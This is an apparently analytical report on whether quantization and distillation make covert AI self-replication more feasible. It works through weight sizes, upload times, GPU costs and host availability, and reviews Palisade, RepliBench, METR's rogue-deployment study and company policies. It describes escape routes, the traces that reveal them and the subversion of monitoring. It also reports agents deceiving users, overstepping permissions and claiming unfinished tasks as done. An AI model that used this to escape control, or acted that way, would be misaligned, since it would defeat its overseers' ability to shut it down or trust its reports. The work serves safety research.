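# How distillation and quantization change the feasibility of covert AI self-copying

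## What an AI model needs in order to copy itself, and where its size matters

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. A computer with room for the weights can run the model, a step engineers call inference. By itself, a model only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a second program, the harness, passes its output to a command line or web browser and returns the results to the model. An agent with a command line can copy its own files to another computer, install them there and start them, as a system administrator would with any other software. Researchers call this self-copying or self-replication, and it worries them because shutting down one copy leaves the others running.

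The size of an AI model's file has long been considered an obstacle to self-copying. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports an estimate that some frontier models, the most capable available, have more than 5 trillion parameters. Models that large have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and switch them off.

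Quantization and distillation are two ordinary engineering methods for making models smaller. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. The model keeps the same architecture and number of weights, but rounding the weights introduces errors. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student has fewer weights, and only testing can show how much of the teacher's ability it has kept. Companies use both methods to make models cheaper to run. Their effect on self-copying is a by-product, and its extent depends on which requirements for self-copying are affected by model size.

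### The requirements

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) require the system to create a "running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality and without human help. The copy has to run as a service that accepts instructions, keep working if the original stops running, and be able to make a further copy. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) say the weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the supporting software) must all reach the other machine. A later technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), uses the same definition.

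To meet this standard, an agent first needs access to its own weights, which depends on its permissions and hardly at all on the model's size. The weights of a closed commercial model sit on the developer's servers, and an agent uses the model through an interface that returns only text. Pan and colleagues tested mainly openly available models for this reason. If OpenAI switched off the server behind one of its models, an agent built on that model would stop, and so would every "copy" of the agent. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In their experiments at the research group Palisade, the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 broke into a test server and installed a working model there, but that model was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model whose files anyone can download.

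The model also needs a machine that can hold and run its weights, and which machines can do so depends almost entirely on the model's size. In the Palisade experiments, the target machine needed about 119 GB of free disk space to store the Qwen model, and enough memory to run it on its GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs.

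The weights also have to reach the new machine. An agent can send them from the machine it runs on, and the transfer time then depends on the file size and connection speed. If the model is public, the new machine can download them instead. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe both routes for a self-spreading program. Both have occurred in practice. In a minority of the successful Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, without any suggestion in its instructions to do so.

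The fourth requirement is a working harness. Its files are tiny compared with the weights, so their size is not an obstacle. The difficulty is that a model copying itself must be competent enough to choose software that suits the machine, match the versions of its components and fix errors specific to that device. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), calls this step the most underrated part of the process that Zhou and Freeman studied, because one unsolved error ends the attempt.

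Small models are at a disadvantage in competence. Pan and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 10% for a model of 14 billion parameters to 70% for one of 123 billion. Shrinking a model therefore lets it run on more machines but may leave it less able to use them. 爱范儿 describes the result as a race between a ceiling on size and a floor on ability. However, the number of parameters needed to reach that floor is not fixed. Air and colleagues tested two generations of a Qwen model, both with 35 billion parameters. The older one produced no working copy in 25 attempts, and the newer one produced 4 in 31. Those numbers are small, but they are consistent with the general improvement of small models.

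Finally, the copy has to keep running, since one that the machine's owner deletes after an hour has achieved little. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) includes this requirement in the broader notion of "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent with that ability can install itself on new systems, earn money, buy computing power with it, and recognise when a strategy has failed and try another. Size matters indirectly, because larger models cost more to run. A copy that occupies a rack of data-centre GPUs must either pay for them or take them from an owner who is paying and has reason to check what they are doing.

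### From parameters to gigabytes

The space that the weights take up follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters (27B) stored at 16 bits each needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory for its weights. At 4 bits it needs 13.5 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with 5 trillion parameters needs 10 TB at 16 bits and still needs 2.5 TB at 4 bits. Holding the 4-bit weights alone would take 32 GPUs with 80 GB each, the size that Air and colleagues used.

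Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the larger model in the Palisade experiments, had almost certainly been quantized already. Its size of 119 GB, divided among 122 billion weights, comes to just under 8 bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, it would have taken 244 GB and would not have fitted on the two 80 GB GPUs that ran it.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, lists Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 26B-A4B as having exactly 25.2 billion parameters, which should take 50.4 GB at 16 bits and 12.6 GB at 4 bits. *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, from the newsletter kaitchup, lists a matching 50 GB for the original but 17.2 GB for one of the 4-bit versions. Google gives the memory needed as 57.7 GB and 14.4 GB, though its page is inconsistent about whether these figures include a margin for overhead. Four-bit formats store scaling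 factors alongside the rounded weights and often leave some parts of the model at higher precision, so the saving from 16 to 4 bits can be closer to threefold than fourfold.

Weights are not the only thing in memory. While a model works, it keeps a record of the text so far, the key-value cache, and this record grows with every token, the word fragment in which models read and write. The model card for Qwen3.6-27B, on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* page, gives enough detail to work out how fast. Of the model's 64 layers, 16 keep a growing record. Each of these stores two sets of numbers (keys and values) for 4 attention heads, with 256 numbers per head, and at 16 bits every number takes 2 bytes:

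2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

A working context of 32,768 tokens adds about 2.1 GB of memory. The full context of 262,144 tokens adds about 17 GB, more than the 4-bit weights take up. These figures would be four times as high if all 64 layers kept a record of the context, so a model's design can affect its memory needs as much as its parameter count does.

Agents use a lot of context because every command and its output is added to it. Air and colleagues divided the work of their open-weight models between two agents, one to break in and one to copy, so that neither would run out of context. When the copying agent still failed, it was usually because its context overflowed or the transfer timed out, which are problems of size rather than skill. A new copy starts with an empty cache, so a long context increases the memory a host needs but not the amount of data to transfer.

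Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes, the number of parameters stored and the number active for any one token. The name Gemma 4 26B-A4B means that the model stores about 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion per token. Parts of such a model consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts, of which 8 work on a given token, plus one shared expert that is always active. The computation per token is therefore close to that of a 4B model, and LM Studio describes the speed as almost the same. But the next token may need different experts, which can't be known in advance, so all 26 billion parameters have to be within reach. According to Google's table, the model needs 14.4 GB at 4 bits, not much less than the 17.5 GB needed by the ordinary 31B model in the same family. For self-copying,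 this design makes slow processors more useful as hosts, but it doesn't shorten the transfer or reduce the memory needed.

That memory can be spread across several devices. Zhou and Freeman split a model among cheap television boxes, none of which could have held it alone, but this made it run much more slowly.

### From gigabytes to hours

Moving the file takes

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ line speed in bits per second

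A home connection is a useful test because home devices are numerous and often badly protected. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, measures broadband coverage by a standard of 100 Mbit/s for downloads and 20 Mbit/s for uploads. In June 2025, 96.9% of people in the United States could get a connection that fast, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026). At 20 Mbit/s, uploading a 4-bit 27B model (13.5 GB) takes an hour and a half, and uploading a 4-bit model with 5 trillion parameters (2.5 TB) takes about 11.6 days.

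| Model and precision | Weights | Upload at 20 Mbit/s | Download at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes |
| 27B, 16 bits | 54 GB | 6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 122B, about 8 bits | 119 GB | 13 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 5 trillion, 4 bits | 2.5 TB | 11.6 days | 2.3 days |
| 5 trillion, 16 bits | 10 TB | 46 days | 9.3 days |

These times assume that the line carries nothing else and never drops. The last column matters mostly for public models. Home lines download much faster than they upload, so a new copy arrives about five times faster if it fetches its weights from a public library than if another household sends them. Over a 10 Gbit/s data-centre connection, 2.5 TB takes a little over half an hour. Transfer time is therefore a serious obstacle on home lines but a slight one between data centres, unless the operator deliberately caps how much data may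 leave.

The two formulas also show how much each method can shrink a model. Quantization reduces the number of bits per weight, which starts at only 16, so going down to 4 bits divides the file size by four. Even at one bit per weight, a model of 5 trillion parameters would take 625 GB. Fitting it into 13.5 GB would require about a fiftieth of a bit per weight, which no rounding scheme can deliver. The number of parameters has no such limit. Going from 5 trillion to 27 billion divides it by 185, but a reduction that large requires a different, smaller model. Quantization can therefore put a mid-sized model on a home computer, but not a frontier model. Getting frontier abilities onto small machines depends on distillation, or on small models improving by other means.

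### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Public discussion of self-copying tends to run together three events in which size plays quite different parts.

In one scenario, a secret frontier model escapes from its developer. It would have to gain access to weights that the company guards, move terabytes of data out of a protected network, and find a GPU cluster elsewhere. Air and colleagues list these as additional barriers for a rogue frontier system, which would have to "exfiltrate or recreate its weights" and might need specialised infrastructure to run them. The second and third barriers grow with the size of the file. Quantization lowers them by a factor of three or four, which would help the model, but it would still need data-centre hardware.

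A public open-weight model that spreads from machine to machine does not have to steal its weights or get them past a security perimeter, because they are already in circulation and the developer cannot recall them. Its size affects only which machines can host it and how long the transfer takes, which are the points where quantization helps most. Kinniment and colleagues' threshold similarly does not require an agent to be able to steal its own weights, because they wanted the test to remain informative after a leak or theft. The experiments in which a model has copied its own weights all used public models of this kind, so they are good evidence of what such models can do but little evidence of whether a company could lose control of a model it keeps on its own servers.

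The remaining case is a distilled descendant, a small student model that is trained on a frontier model's outputs and spreads in its place. Air and colleagues mention distillation as a way a capable system might lower the hardware it needs, but they did not test it. The teacher's weights are never transferred, so limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this. But a person or an agent still has to collect the outputs and pay for the training. The student is also not a copy by the standard of Pan and colleagues, who require the same functionality, or that of Zhang and colleagues, who require the same weights. It is a somewhat weaker successor, and it may not share whatever aims led the teacher to produce it. Once it exists, it faces the same constraints on spreading as any public model of its size.

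### Ability, inclination and concealment

Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can succeed if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). Nothing discussed so far addresses whether a model would copy itself if left alone. Most experiments measure capability, and some deliberately exclude propensity. When an agent in Kinniment and colleagues' experiments refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the agent would make a plan, then let it continue.

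An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides evidence about models' inclination to replicate, but not about whether their size matters. The researchers put agents in charge of a service on a cluster of computers and told them to keep it responsive under heavy load, without telling them to replicate. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both created additional copies of the service in all ten trials. The Qwen model made more copies than the task required every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. An explicit ban on using the cluster's resources cut the share of trials in which OpenAI's o4-mini replicated from 90% to 20%, but Qwen3-32b, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, still replicated in 90%. The experiment did not test the effect of size because the agents only had to request more instances from the cluster's management software, and did not have to find a host or transfer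 a file across the internet.

There is little evidence that models try to copy themselves spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which reported no such attempts in its own evaluations even as the measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Nolan quotes a related objection to the Anthropic study from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who pointed out that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread. His objection is fair if the study is read as evidence that models would spread without being told to. It has less force against the worry that a person might release such a program on purpose, since that person would give the same instruction. Compression matters in both cases because it reduces what a copy requires, whether the model starts copying itself spontaneously or a person tells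 it to.

For self-copying to be covert, the copy must also arrive and keep running without the machine's owner or anyone watching the network noticing. Zhang and colleagues describe concealment as a separate and more alarming possibility, which their success rates do not measure. The Palisade agents did not have to hide either, because their targets had no intrusion detection. Air and colleagues list the traces that such an agent leaves, including large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, newly started inference software and network scanning, but they add that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Such transfers are less routine on a home connection, where their duration depends on the size of the file. Using the connection's full upload capacity, the transfer would take an hour and a half for the 4-bit 27B model and eleven and a half days for the 4-bit frontier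 model.

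## The 2024 rogue replication model and what it assumed about hardware

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do without help, published "The Rogue Replication Threat Model". It describes AI agents that copy themselves from machine to machine outside any human's control. Air and colleagues credit METR with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. AI agents need computers to run on more than any other resource, so the scenario depends heavily on how much hardware each copy uses and who owns that hardware.

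METR had been developing the idea since 2023, when it was also called ARC Evals. That year, Kinniment and colleagues described a self-funding agent that could end up running as thousands or even millions of copies. AI companies have described much the same scenario. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic worries about systems that earn their own money and spend it on running copies of themselves in large operations that are hard to shut down. The definition of autonomous replication in OpenAI's similar *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also includes illegal activity that causes severe harm. OpenAI sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

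In both METR's 2023 scenario and Anthropic's, the agent pays for its machines. That is a natural assumption for a large model, which runs only on hardware that few people own and many companies rent out, but less so for a model that can run on a gaming computer.

The first tests of autonomous replication had little to do with hardware. Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents 12 tasks, and the agents solved only the easiest. Pan and colleagues describe one task as writing a new agent with OpenAI's API, and another as writing a script that restarts the agent whenever its virtual machine restarts. Such an agent needs no GPU and almost no disk space, because the model stays on OpenAI's servers. The tasks measured whether a model could program a successor, which was more in doubt in 2023.

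### What a population of copies would cost

Air and colleagues give cloud rental prices that allow a rough estimate of the scenario's cost. The A100 GPU that ran their 27B model costs $1 to $2 an hour, and the pair of H100s that ran their 122B model costs $5 to $8 an hour. The last two rows of the table below use the same price per H100 for a model of 5 trillion parameters, counting only the 80 GB GPUs needed to hold its weights.

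| Model | GPUs per copy | Rent per hour | Rent per 30 days | 1,000 copies for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 1 | $1–2 | $720–1,440 | $0.7–1.4 million |
| 122B, about 8 bits | 2 | $5–8 | $3,600–5,760 | $3.6–5.8 million |
| 5 trillion, 4 bits | 32 | $80–128 | $58,000–92,000 | $58–92 million |
| 5 trillion, 16 bits | 125 | $313–500 | $225,000–360,000 | $225–360 million |

Quantization to 4 bits cuts the cost of renting hardware for the largest model by a factor of about four. Replacing the 4-bit version with a 27B student would cut it by another factor of 60 to 80, if the student could do the job. A million copies of the 27B model would need a million GPUs, compared with 32 million for the same number of copies of the 4-bit frontier model.

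These figures count copies of the weights. One server can serve several agents at once, so there can be more agents than copies. Sharing makes large models somewhat less expensive per agent than the table indicates, but running even one agent still requires paying for a full copy.

If each copy earns *w* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars an hour in hardware rent, a population of rogue copies that spends all its income on rent can support *w* ÷ *c* copies for every copy it has now. The population grows if this ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Compression lowers *c* because a smaller model needs less hardware, but a smaller model may also earn less, so compression can move the ratio in either direction.

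The available evidence on *w* is unfavorable to the agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. At the prices above, $5,000 would run a 4-bit frontier model for 39 to 63 hours, and a 27B model for three and a half to seven months. The small model would therefore have far longer to find income, but it would be less capable than Opus 4.7.

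An agent that takes over other people's machines pays no rent, so its growth depends on how many machines it can find that are both vulnerable and large enough to hold it. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that an agent can reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Model size has a much clearer effect here than it does on income. They cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that a consumer graphics card of the RTX 5090 generation can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters, which would add gaming computers to the possible hosts. Anthropic's later test used even less powerful devices, television boxes that nobody would rent for AI work.

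### What RepliBench measured

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analyzed the scenario in more detail for *RepliBench*, a set of tests for AI agents. Its researchers started from a successful replication and worked backwards to the four abilities it would require: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the new machines while avoiding a return to human control. They then divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks. In one, the agent has to open a cloud account in a simulated sign-up process. In another, it has to set up copies across a network, and those copies must be able to set up more copies.

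AISI tested seven frontier models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest variants. The measure was pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

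A pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate per attempt, *p*, of 6.7%. If an agent had that rate at each of four steps, its chance of completing all four on the first try would be 0.067⁴, or about 1 in 50,000. With ten tries at each step, the chance would rise to 1 in 16. Some steps would be easier to retry than others. The agent could lose little by failing to rent a computer, but a failed attempt to take weights from a guarded server may alert the people guarding it.

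This is one reason why passing the separate tests does not prove that an agent could replicate. Another is that each test begins from a situation the researchers have prepared, whereas each step in a real attempt begins from the results of the previous one. AISI therefore concludes that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably cannot replicate autonomously, but that a model that passes them all might still fail to complete the whole process. The scores can also understate a model's ability, because some models identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks on which they had taken no action.

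AISI reported that the models still struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require, to get past realistic defences around model weights, and to set up durable agents on new machines from scratch. The first two obstacles arise mainly when a closed model steals its own weights and rents computers. A small public model running on machines it has not rented would face neither, but it would still have to install itself reliably on unfamiliar hardware. That takes competence, which compression is more likely to reduce than to improve.

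RepliBench can't measure how much a smaller footprint would help, because it tests the acting model's skill and not whether a suitable host exists for that model. In the copying tasks, the agent handled weights that the researchers supplied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own weights stayed behind Anthropic's interface.

Later AISI results show a similar pattern. In results from the third quarter of 2025, published that December in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models did best at obtaining computing power and money and were still weak at installing themselves and keeping access. General ability had improved quickly. AISI found that models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40%. AISI added that the abilities needed for replication were improving only in controlled, simplified environments, and the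 same caveat applies to the rise from 5% to 60% that Air and colleagues cite.

### Why two companies dropped the trigger

While these scores were rising, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave self-replication a smaller role in their safety rules.

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic set a threshold for autonomous replication that would automatically require stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. In October 2024, four weeks before METR published its threat model, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not by itself require ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It had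 since concluded that replication abilities at the levels it first considered did not require ASL-3.

That reasoning left open whether greater abilities would require it, but later versions did not restore the trigger. Air and colleagues note that version 3.0, from February 2026, drops replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. The thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. A replicating agent could fall under the sabotage threshold, but only if it was in a position to make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

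In April 2025, OpenAI split the model autonomy category in its framework, keeping self-improvement as a "Tracked Category" and moving autonomous replication to its "Research Categories". Sufficiently capable models need safeguards before release in Tracked Categories, while OpenAI only studies Research Categories. OpenAI said it moved replication because the threat model was not yet mature enough. It also defined the category narrowly, as replication that causes severe harm without using abilities from any Tracked Category. Cybersecurity is a Tracked Category, so an agent that spread by hacking would be covered there instead.

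OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It did not specify which criteria replication failed to meet. A model's size would matter most for the last one. A company that rents out GPUs can switch off a copy in its data centre once it knows about it, but removing a few thousand copies from private homes would require each owner's cooperation.

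Both decisions drew criticism. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to OpenAI's reasoning, calling a policy of defending only against moves one can describe in detail "doomed", particularly for autonomous replication. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that the 2024 policy mentioned replication only in a parenthesis and had nothing on models that steal their own weights. This is slightly overstated, because Anthropic's full definition of the checkpoint also mentions replication. The post's more substantial point is that "containment", which the policy replaced with "security", was meant to cover a model taking its own weights as well as an outsider stealing them.

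The objection that replication was too vague to regulate had some force in 2024 and early 2025, when no one had shown a model breaking into a machine and installing itself there. It is weaker now that Palisade has shown this with public models. Anthropic's argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns how much harm such a model would do. Copying itself doesn't make a mediocre model more capable, and the low end of AISI's range of outcomes is something like an unusually persistent spam bot.

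Neither company's framework treats a smaller footprint as a risk in itself. OpenAI states that models it distils or quantizes from a model below its "High" capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This is sensible if capability is the only concern, since rounding a model's weights does not make it more capable. But a quantized model can run on machines that the original could not, and capability tests don't measure that difference. The difference matters little while the weights stay on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI releases them, the framework calls for a new review where that change could plausibly bring the model to a capability threshold, but none of the thresholds covers replication.

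In 2024, Anthropic removed protection against distillation by outsiders from the security standard for its less capable models. It explained that these models had not reached harmful levels of capability, but said distillation remained a concern for more capable ones.

### Unauthorised copies inside a company

METR's next major study of rogue agents concerned a situation in which the size of the model hardly matters. For the first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work on their own and no human knows about it or has approved it, and that they plausibly had a motive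 to do so. However, they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

80,000 Hours estimates the possible foothold at around one copy of an existing frontier model, running on computing power that the agent's human user could already access. A frontier developer runs models of this size every day on suitable GPUs with fast connections between them. An agent that stays inside the developer's systems doesn't need to send terabytes across the internet or get past an egress limit. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights, and that rule is equally strict whatever the file size.

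Poor judgement held the agents back. METR's David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring, compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting it. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. Rein estimated that the company would catch a badly misaligned model within days, or at most weeks, because doing anything significant would take many separate actions. A smaller model would be harder to notice in the company's computing bills, but it would probably make more of the mistakes that exposed the larger ones.

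The motive also differs from that in the replication scenario. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that grabs extra computing power to complete an assignment has no obvious reason to create thousands of copies of itself. However, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The agents it studied were already completing some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, well beyond the two-to-eight-hour tasks in Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint.

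Compression would become important if such agents tried to leave, because they would then need a host outside the company and the replication scenario's assumptions would apply to them too.

| Assumption | Would a smaller footprint change it? |
|---|---|
| The agent can obtain its weights | Partly: a smaller file is easier to move, but permissions decide who can read it, and public models are available anyway |
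| Copies run on rented data-centre GPUs | **Yes:** gaming computers and some household devices become possible hosts |
| Each copy earns more than it costs | Partly: rent falls, but income may fall too |
| The population reaches thousands or millions | **Yes:** each copy needs fewer GPUs, and more machines are suitable |
| The copies survive attempts to shut them down | Partly: they can spread across more owners, but staying hidden still takes skill |
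| The copies can cause severe harm | No: this depends on ability, which compression tends to reduce |
| Unauthorised copies can run inside an AI company | Hardly: the company already has the necessary hardware |

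## What four-bit quantization costs Gemma and Qwen agents

A 4-bit model fits on many machines that could not hold the 16-bit original, but this helps a self-copying agent only if the 4-bit version can still do the work. Engineers often call 4-bit quantization nearly lossless, based largely on tests in which a model answers one question at a time. An agent instead issues a long series of commands, each of which affects what it can do next. In 2026 several research groups tested quantized models as agents and found little or no loss in most final scores at 4 bits, but some models made many more mistakes before reaching the same score.

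### Rounding a group of weights

Quantization programs work on small groups of weights, commonly 32 or 128 at a time. Each group shares one scale, a number that sets the spacing between the values its weights can take.

A group of four weights might be 0.12, −0.40, 0.33 and 0.05. Four bits can represent 16 different integers, and a simple scheme uses the 15 from −7 to 7. The largest absolute value in the group is 0.40, so the scale is 0.40 ÷ 7, or about 0.0571. The program divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer and stores it. To run the model, it multiplies the integers by the scale to get approximate weights.

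| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Reconstructed weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.10 | 2 | 0.114 | −0.006 |
| −0.40 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.400 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 5.78 | 6 | 0.343 | +0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.057 | +0.007 |

No error can exceed half the scale, which is about 0.029 here. But the largest weight in the group sets the scale for all the others. Jokar (2026) explains in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* that a single outlier forces every ordinary value in its group onto a coarse grid. If the second weight were −4.00 instead of −0.40, the scale would be ten times as large, and the other three weights would round to 0, 0.57 and 0.

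Smaller groups limit the damage an outlier can do, but they need more scales, and the scales take up space too. If each weight takes *b* bits and each scale takes *s* bits and serves *g* weights, then

bits per weight = *b* + *s* ÷ *g*

A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights raises storage from 4 to 4.125 bits per weight, and one shared by 32 weights raises it to 4.5. Jokar gives 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4.5 for NVFP4, two formats that recent AI chips can process directly. A 27B model therefore takes 13.9 to 15.2 GB by the size formula, compared with 13.5 GB at exactly 4 bits.

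### What better rounding and extra training add

Plain rounding treats all weights alike, although errors in some matter much more than errors in others. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run a small sample of text through the trained model to find out which errors matter most. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to offset the errors so far. AWQ scales up the weights that multiply large inputs, so that rounding distorts them less. It scales those inputs down to match, which leaves the layer's output unchanged apart from rounding.

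Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, write the quantity that GPTQ and similar methods try to keep small as

increase in loss ≈ ½ (*r* − *w*)ᵀ *H* (*r* − *w*)

*w* stands for the original weights and *r* for the reconstructed ones. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and the matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, so a large rounding error raises the loss only slightly where the curve is flat.

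GPTQ and AWQ start from a finished model, while quantization-aware training makes rounding part of the training. At every step, the program makes a rounded copy of the full-precision weights, runs the model on that copy, and uses the result to update the full-precision weights. After many steps, the weights settle at values that still work well once rounded.

The table below gives results from Counathe and colleagues for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The figures are averages over eight tests of reasoning, coding and long documents. The 16-bit original averaged 68.4. QUASAR, their version of quantization-aware training, also searches for better scales at every step.

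| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 62.0 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| AWQ | 64.8 | 48.1 | 1.0 |
| GPTQ | 65.7 | 54.1 | 1.8 |
| Standard quantization-aware training | 65.2 | 55.0 | 20.5 |
| QUASAR | 66.1 | 59.5 | 34.8 |

The choice of quantization method changes the score by a few points at 4 bits. A 2-bit model is useless without training, and even with training it is only half as good as the original.

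These figures are for rounding only the weights. Some systems also round the activations, the intermediate results the model computes as it runs, and this can lower scores much more. When Counathe and colleagues converted both to the NVFP4 format using GPTQ, the average score of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 60.9 to 39.4, and the model often failed to finish long answers. Training brought the score back to 55.7. But rounding activations speeds up computation without making the file smaller, so an agent that only needs to fit on a host could skip this step.

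Developers increasingly quantize their own models. According to Jokar, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and a 2026 DeepSeek release come with 4-bit expert weights. Experts hold most of the weights in such models, and the developers keep more sensitive parts at higher precision. The Qwen team publishes an AWQ version of its 32B model. Google released 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 in five sizes on June 5, 2026 (Android Authority, 2026), using quantization-aware training to limit the loss of quality, according to its *Gemma 4 QAT models*. Counathe and colleagues tested one of the smaller Gemma models, E4B, which averaged 38.1 at 16 bits and either 34.0 or 35.6 in Google's 4-bit versions, depending on the file format.

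Models like these are already stored at 4 bits, so neither an agent nor a person has to quantize them to get a small file. The drawback for a self-copying agent is that it can't shrink them much further.

### Flat scores and more errors

The most detailed evidence on how 4-bit quantization affects agents comes from *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They used τ²-bench, a test in which the agent plays a customer-service representative and another model plays the customer. The agent looks up accounts and changes settings by calling tools, and it succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state.

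The test has 114 tasks set in a shop and 114 in a telecom company. Jang and colleagues ran four models on both sets, one conventional and one mixture-of-experts model from each of the Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.6 families. They also ran two older Qwen-3.5 models on the telecom tasks only, for a total of ten combinations of model and company. Each model attempted every task four times at each precision (16, 8 and 4 bits), so each combination had 456 episodes per precision. The simulated customer stayed at 16 bits, so only the agent's precision changed.

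None of the ten final scores changed significantly between 16 and 4 bits. The errors along the way did. On the telecom tasks, the most common error was a call to a tool that the agent did not have. These are the telecom results, with invalid calls as a share of all the agent's calls:

| Model | Score at 16 bits | Score at 4 bits | Invalid calls at 16 bits | Invalid calls at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
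| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.51% | **38.26%** |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.26% | 23.05% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.26% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.26% | **1.21%** |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.61% | 0.43% |

Only the two increases in bold were statistically significant. In the shop, where the usual error was a wrong customer or order number, no model's error rate rose significantly. Eight-bit quantization did little harm in any setting, and Gemma-4-31B's rate of invalid calls fell slightly, to 17.0%.

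Almost all of Gemma's invalid calls named real tools that belonged to the customer. In the telecom test, the customer can run checks on the phone, and the agent is supposed to ask for them. In one episode, the 4-bit agent correctly traced a fault to the phone's network setting and had the customer fix it. But it also tried to run two of the customer's checks itself, one four times and the other six times. The tenth failed call ended the episode with a score of zero. The 16-bit agent made the same diagnosis, asked the customer to run the checks and succeeded.

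### The error budget

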